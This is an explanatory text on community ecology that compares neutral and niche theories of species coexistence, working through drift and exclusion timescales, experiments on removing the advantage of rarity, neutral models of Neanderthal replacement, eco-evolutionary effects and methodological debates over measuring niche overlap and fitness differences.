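*A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) recounts that Hubbell's model matched some records of how many species are common and how many are rare better than the curves ecologists associated with niche theory. Its defenders concluded that chance and limited dispersal can shape a community more than differences between species do. But both sides now accept that a good fit to such records cannot settle the argument, because models with stabilizing mechanisms can fit them too.

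Hubbell also argued that limited dispersal slows exclusion when species are not equal. If the better competitor's seeds fail to reach some sites, weaker species take those sites without having to compete with it. Weaker species may therefore persist for a very long time before they are excluded, even in a community that is not neutral.

### How long exclusion takes

The simplest way to compare drift with competition is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. Take a community of one million individuals that all die at the end of each generation. Each place in the next generation goes to the offspring of a parent drawn at random. If S and W are equal and W starts with a share p of the community, the average time until one of them is gone is

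−2N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] generations

where N is the number of individuals. When each species starts with half, this comes to 2N ln 2, or about 1.4 million generations. Each species' chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. If W starts with only 1 percent, one species is gone after about 112,000 generations on average, and 99 times out of 100 it is W. The exact figures depend on the model. If individuals die one at a time instead of all together, drift works twice as fast.

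Now give each S individual 1 percent more offspring on average. The ratio of W to S then falls by about 1 percent per generation, and W declines from half a million to a single individual in ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or roughly 1,400 generations. Chance usually removes the last few dozen somewhat earlier. Larger advantages work faster:

| S's advantage in offspring | Generations until one W is left |
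|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 100% | 20 |

An equalizing mechanism, which narrows the fitness gap, moves W up this table. Cutting S's advantage from 10 percent to 1 percent lets W persist almost ten times as long. For trees with a generation of 50 years, that means about 70,000 years instead of 7,000, though a conservation manager might be satisfied with either. But W still declines in both cases, and making the two species equally fit would only replace a steady decline with a random one.

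A small advantage from being rare has a much larger effect. Suppose S keeps its 1 percent advantage, but whichever species is in the minority gets a growth bonus that rises to 2 percent as its share approaches zero. W now grows by about 1 percent per generation when scarce and settles at a quarter of the community. In a community of a million individuals, W would take far longer than the age of the universe to die out by chance.

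How long W persists also depends on community size. With 1,000 individuals, the same bonus would keep W in the community for less than 3,000 generations on average, about twice as long as two equal species with no bonus would last together. A species dying out in a small nature reserve is therefore weak evidence that it lacked protection in the larger community it came from.

### From neutral to strongly stabilized

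Adler and colleagues (2007) treated neutrality as one end of a range instead of a rival to niche theory. A perfectly neutral community has no fitness differences and no advantage to being rare. Real communities may have a little or a lot of each. Ecologists can then usefully ask whether diversity survives because strong stabilization overcomes large fitness differences or because weak stabilization is enough for nearly equal species.

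They illustrated this with a simpler version of the annual-plant model that Godoy and colleagues later used, in which every seed germinates. Here λ is again a plant's seed number without competition, while α is the harm that plants do to the other species as a fraction of the harm they do to their own. In a field of S, a scarce W multiplies each year by

λ_W / (1 + α(λ_S − 1))

The values below are theirs, and the last column follows from the formula:

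| Case | λ_W | λ_S | α | A scarce W multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly neutral | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal fitness, weak stabilization | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Nearly equal fitness, no stabilization | 9.8 | 10.2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Large fitness gap, no stabilization | 7.2 | 12.8 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Smaller fitness gap, strong stabilization | 8.1 | 11.9 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| Large fitness gap, strong stabilization | 7.2 | 12.8 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

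W shrinks by 4 percent a year in two of these cases. In the first, the species are almost neutral, while in the second, S makes nearly twice as many seeds and strong stabilization offsets most of that advantage. An ecologist who measured only W's decline could not tell the two cases apart. Without stabilization, W would still shrink by 4 percent a year in the first case, but it would lose almost half its population every year in the second.

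Adler and colleagues thought perfect neutrality was unlikely because species are never identical. They also ruled out large fitness differences without stabilization because these lead to rapid exclusion. They did not know where real communities fall among the remaining possibilities.

Some theorists doubt that the range exists in this form. In *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019) used models of species and their resources to argue that a change in niche overlap almost always changes the fitness ratio as well. A community therefore cannot simply move from neutrality to strong stabilization while its fitness ratio stays the same. Their objection concerns how biological changes move a community around the range, and a scarce species' growth rate remains just as useful as a test.

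### Taking away the advantage of rarity

The 2007 paper also proposed an experiment to remove the advantage of rarity and see how quickly diversity fell. Levine and HilleRisLambers carried it out in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (2009), using ten annual plant species that grow on serpentine soils in California.

The researchers could not remove a plant's niche directly, so they controlled the seeds instead. They sowed small plots with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among the ten species. In the control plots, they harvested all the seeds at the end of the season, allowed for seeds surviving in the soil, and sowed the resulting mixture at the same total weight in a new plot next to the old one. Each species' share therefore rose or fell according to how well it had done.

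In the other plots, the researchers measured each species' germination, seed survival and seed production. From these they calculated how fast its population would have grown if each plant had harmed other species as much as it harmed its own. They then sowed the next year's plot in the proportions implied by these growth rates. A species got no benefit from becoming scarce, because the calculated rates reflected only average fitness.

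The calculated growth rates differed between species by several orders of magnitude. The model projected that, without niche differences, the sage *Salvia columbariae* would make up 99.9 percent of the community within 15 years. A second method gave 29 years. Both times are far too short for near-equality to explain why the ten species live together.

After two generations, diversity was a third lower in the plots without the advantage of rarity than in the control plots. Levine and HilleRisLambers measured diversity with the Shannon index, which is higher when there are more species and their shares are more even. The gap was 0.67, almost the difference between ten equally common species and five. To test whether drift could have produced this gap, they ran 100,000 simulations of ten identical species with the same numbers of individuals. The probability of a gap that large was below 0.0001.

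They also sowed species at different shares of the community and found that population growth rose when a species became rare. This showed the advantage of rarity directly, whereas the main experiment had relied on a model to decide what to sow.

The results are strong evidence against neutrality in this community, though they do not prove that all ten species would persist. Diversity also fell in the control plots, by more than drift could explain. Two generations were too few to tell whether the species were moving from equal shares toward a stable but uneven mixture or whether some were being excluded. The experiment also removed all the niche differences at once, so it could not show which ones mattered.

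In a later experiment, Godoy and colleagues also found fitness differences much too large for a neutral community, but their results suggested that niche differences offset them in only a few species pairs.

### The replacement of the Neanderthals

Researchers have also used neutral models to study why Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years when modern humans spread there from Africa, and the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that the replacement can be explained without the assumption, common to many explanations, that modern humans must have had some advantage.

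In their model, Europe and the Levant hold a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take a vacant territory. Neither species has any advantage.

If migration runs only out of Africa, modern humans always replace Neanderthals eventually, because new migrants can re-establish the modern human population in Europe if it dies out, while Neanderthal extinction is permanent. The rate of migration affects only how long this takes.

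Kolodny and Feldman asked whether drift could produce an overlap as short as the archaeological one, which they took to be 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject drift only if territories changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. They considered such slow turnover extreme.

Some simulations also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. When Africa held ten times as many bands and equal numbers migrated each way, Neanderthals still took over only about a tenth of the time. A migrant band's descendants are much more likely to take over a small population than a large one.

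Kolodny and Feldman argue that drift outweighs any competitive advantage smaller than about 1 divided by the population size, not that Neanderthals and modern humans were equal. A 1 percent advantage decides the outcome in a community of a million, but it may hardly matter among a few hundred people. Neanderthals might therefore have died out even if they had a modest advantage.

The model shows that the Neanderthals' disappearance is not in itself evidence of inferiority, but it is weaker as an explanation of what happened. Much of the result comes from modern humans having a reserve population in Africa that Neanderthals could not replace, and a larger population may itself reflect better land or a better way of living. Estimates of the Neanderthal population are also so uncertain, ranging from 5,000 to 70,000, that failing to rule out drift is weak evidence for it.

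Others hold that modern humans did have an advantage. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated both groups migrating, competing and interbreeding as the ice-age climate changed. He got a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. The model does not specify why they were better, but his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, suggests hunting techniques, resistance to disease or higher fertility. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues reconstructed where each group could live and found that they exploited similar niches. That supports competition between them, but the neutral model also assumes similar niches, so the finding cannot show which group was the better competitor.

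Neanderthals may also have died out without any competitor. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* argues that such small populations could have disappeared through their own internal dynamics, and notes that Kolodny and Feldman still assumed competition for the same habitats.

*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey of 216 respondents, mostly researchers in the field. On a scale from 0 to 6, demographic causes scored 3.4, environmental causes 3.1 and competition 2.4, though opinion on competition was deeply divided. Small population size scored highest of the individual factors, at 4.4.

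### Practical signs

Long coexistence, a good match to a neutral model's abundances, and visible random fluctuations are all poor guides, because each can occur with or without stabilization. Tests that change the species' shares, or compare separate communities, are more informative:

| Test | Stable coexistence | Slow exclusion of W | Drift between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make W scarce | W recovers | W keeps declining | W's share wanders without a trend |
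| Start plots with different shares | Shares converge | W declines in every plot | Shares wander independently |
| Compare isolated communities | A similar mixture persists in each | S wins in nearly all | Different species win |
| Make the community ten times larger | W lasts enormously longer | W lasts slightly longer | Both last about ten times longer |

The same diatoms stayed common over long periods in the pond sediments that puzzled Hutchinson. By these signs, that looks more like stable coexistence than drift.

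For extinct populations, the only evidence may be the course of the replacement. Kolodny and Feldman point out that a species with a strong advantage should rise almost steadily once it is established, whereas under drift the eventual winner sometimes becomes fairly common and then becomes rarer again. A steady final rise does not prove an advantage, because many of their neutral simulations also ended that way.

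With living species, slow exclusion is easier to detect in larger communities. In an evenly split community of a million individuals, a 1 percent disadvantage lowers W's share by about 0.25 percentage points in a generation, while drift typically moves it by only 0.05 points. Among 100 individuals, drift moves it by about 5 points and hides the decline, so ecologists need many replicates when they study small plots.

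Ecologists also need to follow the whole life cycle. Many trees suppress their own seedlings more than those of other species, but Adler and colleagues warn that an opposite effect at a later stage could cancel this benefit. Immigration can also mislead ecologists, as it did around the salty refuge. If W disappears from a plot after they block seeds from outside, it had relied on the surrounding land to persist.

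## Checking whether evolution will undo coexistence

A species that recovers from rarity today may lose that ability later. Niche overlap and competitive ability both depend on inherited traits, such as root depth in plants or bill shape in birds, and natural selection can change those traits while the species compete. In the original example with S and W, where overlap is 0.4 and the fitness ratio is 2, W dies out if overlap alone rises past 0.5 or the ratio alone rises past 2.5.

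Both limits come from one condition, that overlap multiplied by the fitness ratio must stay below 1. The product is now 0.8, so it can rise by a quarter before W starts to decline, which takes about 22 generations at 1 percent per generation. If overlap and the ratio both rise, a 12 percent increase in each is enough to make W decline. But a fall in one can offset a rise in the other. If overlap rises to 0.6 while the ratio falls to 1.5, the product is 0.9 and W persists.

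### Diverging and converging

In the earlier example of two seed-eating birds, W eats small seeds at a rate of 1 and large seeds at a rate of 3. Suppose bill shape is inherited, and a W bird that eats one kind of seed faster eats the other slower by the same amount. Where S is common and has eaten most of the small seeds, an ordinary W bird gets 2.2 units of food, while one with rates of 0.5 and 3.5 gets 2.5 and can raise more young. As these birds spread, overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The fitness ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.7, but the highest ratio that allows coexistence rises more, from 1.7 to 2.2, so W becomes safer from exclusion.

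Ecologists call this kind of change character displacement. *Moving character displacement beyond characters* (Germain, Williams and colleagues, 2018) defines it as competition-driven evolution that makes populations living beside a competitor differ from populations of the same species living without one.

W would evolve the other way on an island without S. There W eats mostly large seeds, leaving 0.4 units of them and 0.8 of small ones. A bird that eats each kind at a rate of 2 gets 2.4 units, while an ordinary bird gets only the 2 it needs, so the population evolves towards an even diet. If S then arrives, overlap is 0.89 and the fitness ratio is 1.34, above the limit of 1.12. W declines unless it evolves back towards large seeds in time, a recovery called evolutionary rescue.

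Species can also converge while they live together. This tends to happen when the range of usable resources is narrow, or when no resource can replace another, as with the light and nutrients that plants need. Selection may then make each species better at getting the same resources, and W's survival depends on which species improves more.

### What divergence costs

Pastore and Barabás and three colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, modelled both changes at once. Each individual has a trait, such as bill size, that determines which resources it uses. One trait value, set at zero, is best for growth, and growth falls with the square of the distance from it. Individuals with similar values compete most. Selection therefore pulls both species towards zero and pushes them away from each other. If the species vary equally around their averages,

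ρ = exp[−(μ_S − μ_W)² / (ω² + 4σ²)]

κS/κW = (K_S θ² − μ_S² − σ²) / (K_W θ² − μ_W² − σ²)

Here μ is a species' average trait value and σ is the spread of values within a species. The competition width, ω, is how different two individuals' trait values must be for them to avoid competing strongly. K is a species' growth potential at the best trait value. The environmental breadth, θ, is larger where individuals lose less growth by having traits far from that value.

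The table shows what happens when S is at the best value and W is at different distances from it. Both species have a growth potential of 1, σ is 1 and ω is 0.6.

| W's distance from S | Overlap | Limit on fitness ratio | Ratio if θ = 3 | Ratio if θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.24 | 4.19 | 4.57 | 1.35 |

The middle row at θ = 3 reproduces the original example. If W moves further from S, to 2.5, the two species overlap less, but W loses so much growth that S excludes it. In the broader environment, the same move reduces W's growth only slightly, and W persists. So evidence that two species have diverged in bill size or root depth does not show that they have become more likely to coexist.

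When both species evolve from the middle row at θ = 3, W moves towards the best value, because the growth it gains outweighs the extra competition. S moves to the other side of the best value. They finish equally far from it, with an overlap of 0.44 and a fitness ratio of 1, so W ends up as numerous as S. If θ is 2, any two species that survive at first both evolve to the best value. Their overlap is then 1, and the slightest advantage in growth potential lets S exclude W.

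W catches up at θ = 3 only because S's advantage came from its position. Growth potential is fixed in the model, so if S grows better at every trait value, evolution along this one trait cannot remove that advantage.

Pastore and Barabás ran the model with more than three million combinations of settings and starting points. Broader environments led to lower overlap and more coexistence. Pairs that coexisted had usually changed mainly in overlap or mainly in the fitness ratio, while large changes in both usually meant that one species was going extinct. For given settings, all the pairs that coexisted reached the same final overlap and fitness ratio, wherever they had started.

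They conclude that evolution is often destructive for coexistence. The model better supports the claim that evolution can be destructive, because how often exclusion occurs depends on the settings and starting points they chose, and some species started very far from the best value. The model also has only one evolving trait, and a second, independent trait might give species more ways to diverge.

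### Evolution that never settles

In this model the traits eventually stop changing, and ecologists can then apply the usual formulas to the final state. But selection on a species may reverse each time it goes from common to rare, as it did for the W birds. For such cases, Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine (2022), in *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory*, keep the invasion test but change when ecologists measure the competition coefficients. W's test uses coefficients measured after both species have adapted to S being common, and S's test uses coefficients measured after both have adapted to W being common. Overlap becomes

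ρ = √(α_WS|S × α_SW|W / (α_SS|S × α_WW|W))

where "|S" means "after adapting to S being common". The fitness ratio changes in the same way.

They illustrate this with a model of a species that has two genotypes. Suppose it is a plant, and call the genotypes toxic and mild. Toxic plants do well against a rival species, but mild plants outcompete them when the two grow together. Each genotype limits itself by 1, as does the rival:

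| | Effect of the rival on it | Its effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic plants | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Mild plants | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Both species persist because selection on the plant changes with which species is common. When the rival is common, selection favours toxic plants, which grow at 0.75 of their maximum rate. When the plant is common again, mild plants replace the toxic ones, and the rival can grow at 0.25 of its maximum rate. An ecologist who tested only one type of plant would wrongly predict exclusion, either of the rival by toxic plants or of mild plants by the rival.

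With the new definitions, overlap is 0.43 and the fitness ratio is 1.7, below the limit of 2.3. On the logarithmic scale that Yamamichi and colleagues use, about four fifths of the stabilization comes from the plant becoming a better competitor when it is rare, and the rest comes from ordinary niche differences.

This result depends on a trade-off between competing well against one's own species and competing well against others. Without it, a genotype that did well against both would take over, and the cycle would stop. Lankau and Strauss found such a trade-off in a mustard that makes toxic chemicals, but Yamamichi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common it is.

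### Can a rare species adapt in time?

The framework also assumes that a species adapts to being rare before it dies out. This assumption is easiest to meet when evolution is fast compared with population change, but slow evolution can be enough if the species survives at low numbers for a long time. Yamamichi and colleagues therefore describe the growth rate from their method as the maximum a rare species could achieve.

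A small population usually carries less genetic variation for selection to act on. It also has less time to adapt before it disappears, and chance deaths may remove a useful gene that only a few individuals carry.

Strong selection can make up for some of this. When W is scarce, selection on it is stronger because most of its competitors belong to S, while S individuals compete mostly with each other. In the model of Pastore and Barabás, a trait evolves in proportion to its heritability (the share of its variation that parents pass on) multiplied by the strength of selection. At the start of the θ = 3 example, S outnumbers W about eight to one, and selection on W is 3.4 times as strong as on S. W therefore evolves faster than S unless its heritability is less than about 30 percent of S's.

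A common species can still respond to a scarce one. *Simulated Range Expansion Suggests Rapid Change in Biotic Resistance* describes experiments with duckweeds, tiny floating plants that reproduce quickly. The researchers exposed populations of a northern resident, *Lemna minor*, to low densities of *Spirodela polyrhiza*, which may spread north as the climate warms. They looked for changes in the resident, including both genetic evolution and responses by individual plants, and they call the work a proof of concept.

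### Duckweeds in experimental ponds

The best-known field test used the same two duckweeds. For *An experimental test of the effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence*, Turcotte, Hart and Levine (2017) grew the two species in competition for about 15 generations. In one treatment, the researchers let the species evolve together. In the other, they regularly replaced the competing plants with plants from single-species stocks, so the populations kept competing but could not adapt to each other. They tracked genetic change with molecular markers and fitted competition models to estimate any changes in niche and fitness differences.

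Most of the evolution was in *L. minor*. Two of its genotypes came to dominate without coevolution, but genotype frequencies stayed much more even with it. Coevolution doubled *L. minor*'s growth rate at low density but also made it more sensitive to crowding by both species, which cancelled the benefit. The fitness difference shifted in favour of *S. polyrhiza*, previously the inferior competitor, and the species' relative abundances reversed.

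The team published the experiment in 2019 and gave its length as 10 to 15 generations. They reported that evolution brought the two species' population trajectories closer together but did not change the prediction of whether they would coexist. Pastore and Barabás summarize the published result as a switch in which species was dominant, with no change in niche overlap. This is strong evidence that evolution can alter competition within a few months or years. In this case it helped the weaker species by changing competitive ability, rather than by reducing overlap as character displacement would have.

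Traits can also change without genetic evolution, because individuals develop differently beside a competitor. *Phenotypic plasticity promotes species coexistence* (2022) combined an experiment with a model and showed that such changes let two aquatic plants coexist. The theory would have wrongly predicted exclusion if each plant had been measured only in its usual surroundings.

### Other experiments

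Two kinds of food should give species a good opportunity to diverge. Hausch, Fox and Vamosi (2017), in *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, gave bean beetles both adzuki beans and lentils. *Callosobruchus maculatus* was the better competitor on the beans but did badly on lentils, while *C. chinensis* could eat both. The researchers kept ten single-species populations of each beetle and twenty mixed populations. After 4, 8 or 12 generations, they tested whether each species could invade the other.

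*C. chinensis* became better at using lentils whether or not its competitor, *C. maculatus*, was present, and it got no worse at using beans. The researchers had expected it to specialize on lentils when it lived with *C. maculatus*. *C. chinensis* also became better at invading over time, while *C. maculatus* did not. Species that had evolved together were no more likely to be able to invade each other than species that had evolved apart. However, the experiment had only three or four populations per treatment at each test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

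*Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence* reports a more recent experiment in which evolution did reduce the chances of coexistence. *Amphidinium* dominated the communities whether the algae in them had evolved alone or among several competitors, but it dominated more strongly when they had evolved among competitors. The differences in competitive ability had grown without changing the ranking of the species. The researchers suggest that a species may improve its ability to get several resources at once, in which case no trade-off would protect its competitors.

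Germain, Srivastava and Angert (2019), in *The evolutionary ecology of species coexistence*, compared populations of two grasses, *Vulpia microstachys*, a native of western North America, and an invader, from places where the species grow together and places where they grow apart. In the results they published in 2020, the native, which was the weaker competitor, had evolved a stronger competitive effect and resisted invasion better. The traits they measured had not changed, so measuring those traits alone would not have revealed the change in competition.

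Pastore and Barabás also cite competing protists from pitcher plants, which became more equal in competitive ability with no change in niche overlap. In another of their examples, strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolved lower overlap, while their competitive differences changed in no consistent direction. Pastore and Barabás suggest that evolution may have degraded coexistence in the duckweeds, grasses and protists. That seems too pessimistic, because the protists became more equal, which makes coexistence easier to stabilize.

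Classic examples of character displacement in nature are weak evidence that evolution usually helps competitors coexist, because where evolution led to exclusion, there is no longer a pair to study. Laboratory experiments avoid this bias, and in them competitive ability has changed more often than niche overlap has shrunk.

### What to measure

To predict whether coexistence will last, researchers should measure all four competition coefficients twice, once after both species have adapted to W being rare among S, and once after both have adapted to S being rare among W. Many experiments instead compare species that evolved together with species that evolved apart. Yamamichi and colleagues point out that neither group has adapted to the conditions of an invasion. The comparison works if the species settle into a steady mixture, but it can miss coexistence that depends on continuing evolution.

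Preparing the populations is hard because researchers have to keep each species rare for many generations without losing it. They also need to know how much heritable variation each species has and how much growth it gives up by becoming different from its competitor. In the original example, a measured overlap of 0.4 and fitness ratio of 2 would be reassuring if W could reduce its overlap without giving up much growth. They would be much less reassuring if S still had plenty of heritable variation in competitive ability and W had almost none.

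## Checking whether the result depends on the method

Some conclusions about coexistence also depend on how ecologists define and calculate overlap and fitness. In the original example, only the harm each unit of S did to W changed, rising from 0.8 to 1.25. This raised overlap from 0.4 to 0.5 and the fitness ratio from 2 to 2.5, and W died out. An ecologist who saw only overlap and the fitness ratio might conclude that W was lost partly because the niches had become more alike and partly because S had become a better competitor.

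Overlap and the fitness ratio always seem to contribute equally because of how they are calculated. Multiplying that coefficient by any number multiplies both of them by the number's square root.

A change can also seem to protect W when it does not. If W's effect on S halves from 0.2 to 0.1, overlap falls to 0.28, so the niche difference grows from 0.6 to 0.72. But the fitness ratio rises to 2.8, and W's invasion growth rate stays at 0.2 r_W.

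### Why overlap and fitness change together

Competition coefficients summarize biology, so the two quantities might still have separate causes at a deeper level. In their 2019 paper, Song and colleagues tested this with MacArthur's model of species that share a range of foods. Suppose S and W are birds that eat seeds of many sizes. Let x be the size that a species eats best, measured from the most abundant size. Let b be the range of sizes each bird eats and v the range of sizes available. In one version of the model,

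ρ = exp[−(x_S − x_W)² / 4b²]

κS/κW = exp[(x_W² − x_S²) / 2(b² + v²)]

Both formulas contain x and b, so a change in either bird's diet nearly always changes both overlap and fitness. The table shows what happens when b is 1, v is 2, S prefers seeds at 0.5 and W prefers larger ones:

| Distance between preferred sizes | Overlap | Limit on fitness ratio | Fitness ratio | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Drifts |
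| 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.011 | Dies out |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.08 | Dies out |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.22 | Persists |

W survives if it is different enough from S, can linger if the two are identical, and dies out in between. Overlap is greatest when the species are identical, and a smooth curve is almost flat near its peak, so a small shift in diet hardly reduces overlap. The fitness ratio has no such peak there. Halving a small shift therefore halves the fitness difference but cuts the niche difference to a quarter.

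This leaves a gap in the 2007 scale, which runs from neutrality to strong niches. On that scale, nearly identical species can coexist because they need very little stabilization. Barabás and colleagues reject that claim because a tiny difference between species usually provides even less stabilization than the species need.

One exception is when S prefers exactly the most abundant size. Its fitness is then also at a peak, and in this example a W with any other preference persists. Song and colleagues accept that the scale is easier to defend in small communities, where chance can outweigh a slight advantage.

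Chesson takes a different view. Song and colleagues quote him as writing that overlap "is independent of how well the species are adapted to the environment". He has also identified conditions under which overlap and fitness vary separately. Song and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but find them very restrictive when diets change. Chesson's view seems more useful for some environmental changes. In MacArthur's model, for instance, an extra cause of death lowers a species' fitness without changing overlap.

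Experiments cannot easily show whether overlap and fitness are independent. The two may rise together in some pairs of species and move in opposite directions in others, so the measured correlation could be weak even if they are connected.

### Two meanings of stabilization

In 2000 Chesson divided each species' invasion growth rate into the rate it would have without stabilizing mechanisms and the amount those mechanisms add. In 2003 he instead scaled each species' invasion growth rate by that species' sensitivity to competition and defined stabilization as the average of the scaled rates across the community. A species' fitness difference is then its own scaled rate minus this average.

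Dividing each species' invasion growth rate by its maximum growth rate gives 0.2 for W and 0.8 for S in the original example. Stabilization is 0.5, and the fitness differences are −0.3 for W and +0.3 for S. When the effect of S on W rises to 1.25, the scaled rates become −0.25 and 0.8. Stabilization then falls by 45 percent, to 0.275, while the niche difference falls by only 17 percent, from 0.6 to 0.5. Both calculations show that W dies out, but they give different values for the loss of stabilization.

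No other choice of scaling would make the two sets of definitions match. Song and colleagues prove this from the fact that, with two species, the 2003 fitness differences are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so their ratio is always −1, while κS/κW is always positive.

The community average can also be high when one species is about to disappear. Barabás and colleagues compare two communities, one with scaled invasion growth rates of 10 and 10, and the other with 21 and −1. Stabilization is 10 in both, but only the first pair coexists. They regard stabilization and fitness differences as summary statistics that contain no more information than the invasion growth rates. A conservation manager may therefore learn more from the rate of the rarest species than from the average.

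Many ecologists have overlooked the revision. By 2018 Chesson's 2000 paper had more than 2,200 citations and the 2003 paper about 50. Most studies calculated overlap and the fitness ratio from the two-species formulas instead of using either version.

### Large fluctuations and many species

Chesson's 1994 method divides an invasion growth rate into contributions from mechanisms such as the storage effect by replacing each species' growth curve with a quadratic approximation. The two curves match closely only near the point where the population holds steady, so the method assumes that fluctuations are small.

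In the earlier example of relative nonlinearity, the approximation was off by about 0.08 a year when the resource swung between 0.2 and 2.75. If the resource swings only between 1.275 and 1.675, the fluctuations reduce S's growth rate by 0.0053 a year, and the approximation gives the same figure. Adler and colleagues write in their 2026 review that the relative strength of different mechanisms may also change with the size of the disturbance.

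The method works best when species share a single limiting factor. With several, tiny measurement errors can drastically change the result. In an example from Barabás and colleagues, three species use two resources. The first uses each resource at a rate of 1, and the second uses each at a rate of 2. If an ecologist measures one of the first species' rates as 1.001 instead of 1, an error too small for field measurements to rule out, the calculated invasion growth rate of the third species is either +500 or −499.5, depending on which of the two rates is wrong.

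Large communities increase the work as well as the error. To apply the usual invasion test to 100 species, an ecologist would have to analyse 100 communities of 99 species each. Complex dynamics can also make the test unreliable, because an invader can increase at first, drive out the resident and then die out itself.

Barabás and colleagues also reject the claim that species coexist whenever each limits itself more than it limits any other, which is true of two species but not always of three. Suppose three bird species specialize on small, medium and large seeds, and each has a maximum growth rate of 1. Each unit of a species' density lowers its own growth rate by 1, that of a species one seed size away by 0.8, and that of a species two sizes away by 0.2. The medium-seed species could coexist with either of the others alone. But when those two live together, they settle at densities of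 0.83 each and lower its growth rate by 1.33, so it dies out.

A faster-growing medium-seed bird would not solve the problem. It needs a maximum growth rate above 1.33 to invade the other two, but once established, it drives both out if that rate is above 1.25. Barabás and colleagues found the same kind of priority effect in a model of three evenly spaced species with no differences in competitive advantage.

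### How far growth rates can change

Saavedra, Rohr and colleagues (2017), in *A structural approach for understanding multispecies coexistence*, start from a different question. They hold the competition coefficients fixed and calculate which maximum growth rates would allow every species to keep a positive density. For two species, the condition is

α_WS/α_SS < r_W/r_S < α_WW/α_SW

The coefficients here are absolute losses of growth. If S and W both have a maximum growth rate of 1, the values in the original table do not change, and r_W/r_S, which is then 1, must lie between 0.8 and 5 for both to persist. A drought that lowered only W's maximum growth rate would eliminate W once the loss reached 20 percent, while S could lose almost 80 percent of its own. If the effect of S on W rises to 1.25, the range narrows to 1.25–5, and W would need to grow at least 25 percent faster to survive.

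This calculation is easier to extend to many species than overlap is. Ecologists can compare the range for a whole community with the range expected from its pairs to measure how much the species affect each other indirectly. Saavedra and colleagues did this for groups of three and four Californian annual plants. According to Barabás and colleagues, analysing the whole community substantially changed the conclusions earlier studies had drawn from pairs.

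But positive densities do not guarantee stable coexistence. If the medium-seed bird has a maximum growth rate of 1.3, there is a steady state with all three birds at a density of 0.5, but a slight disturbance can eliminate one or more of them. Ecologists have to check stability separately, which is often very difficult in large communities.

The structural approach is most useful when the expected threat, such as drought or harvesting, mainly changes growth rates. It is less informative about changes in competition. In 2020, Song and colleagues combined it with the standard theory and found that two-species communities that tolerate larger changes in growth rates usually tolerate smaller changes in competition strength. Pairs of 18 Californian annuals tolerated larger changes in growth rates than in competition strength.

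### Switching off one process

A conservation manager may instead want to know how much a particular process, such as variable rainfall, helps a species. For this purpose, *An expanded modern coexistence theory for empirical applications* (Ellner, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) extends the simulation method that Letten's team used for nectar yeasts to more processes. An ecologist can remove some processes from a model and keep others, and the method also works when fluctuations are large.

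It also measures how processes work together. Suppose W's invasion growth rate is:

- −0.10 with steady rainfall and no soil diseases
- −0.04 with variable rainfall alone
- −0.06 with soil diseases alone
- +0.05 with both.

Variable rainfall adds 0.06 on its own and soil diseases add 0.04. Together, these separate effects would bring W only to zero. The remaining 0.05 comes from the interaction between the two. Ellner and colleagues applied the method to diatoms in fluctuating temperatures, to plant–soil feedbacks and to two other plant communities.

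The answer depends on what replaces the process the ecologist removes. In the earlier example of two seed-eating birds, a scarce W bird gets 2.2 units of food because it prefers large seeds. A W bird with no preference would get 1.6, and one with S's preference would get 1. W's preference therefore adds 0.6 units by one comparison and 1.2 by the other, and both comparisons are reasonable.

Adler and colleagues accept that no comparison is uniquely correct and call the choice "more art than science". They argue that the ambiguity comes from open-ended questions about coexistence, and that researchers should choose the comparison that best fits their hypothesis. This is a fair defence if researchers state the comparison precisely, but two estimates of the "same" mechanism may not be comparable because they can rest on different comparisons.

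In 2020, Jürg Spaak and Frederik De Laender redefined niche and fitness differences so that ecologists could calculate them for a wider range of models. Their niche difference compares a species' invasion growth rate with its growth rate without competitors and its growth rate if niche overlap were complete. In the original example, W would grow at r_W without competitors and at −r_W with complete overlap. Its invasion growth rate, 0.2 r_W, is 60 percent of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, so the niche difference is 0.6, as before.

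In other models, different definitions of overlap may give different results. Adler and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Spaak and others as evidence of this. Anyone comparing overlap between studies should therefore recalculate it the same way for all of them.

### Patterns or causes?

Ecologists can estimate overlap or the storage effect precisely without knowing the biology behind it. In 2022, Mark McPeek and Peter Abrams each argued that ecologists need to explain coexistence through the underlying processes and traits.

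Adler and colleagues agree that the theory's terms describe statistical patterns, but see this as an advantage. Because the terms are not tied to any particular biology, ecologists can use them to compare deserts with lakes. The estimates can also be a first step towards finding the cause, as they were for the desert annuals near Tucson.

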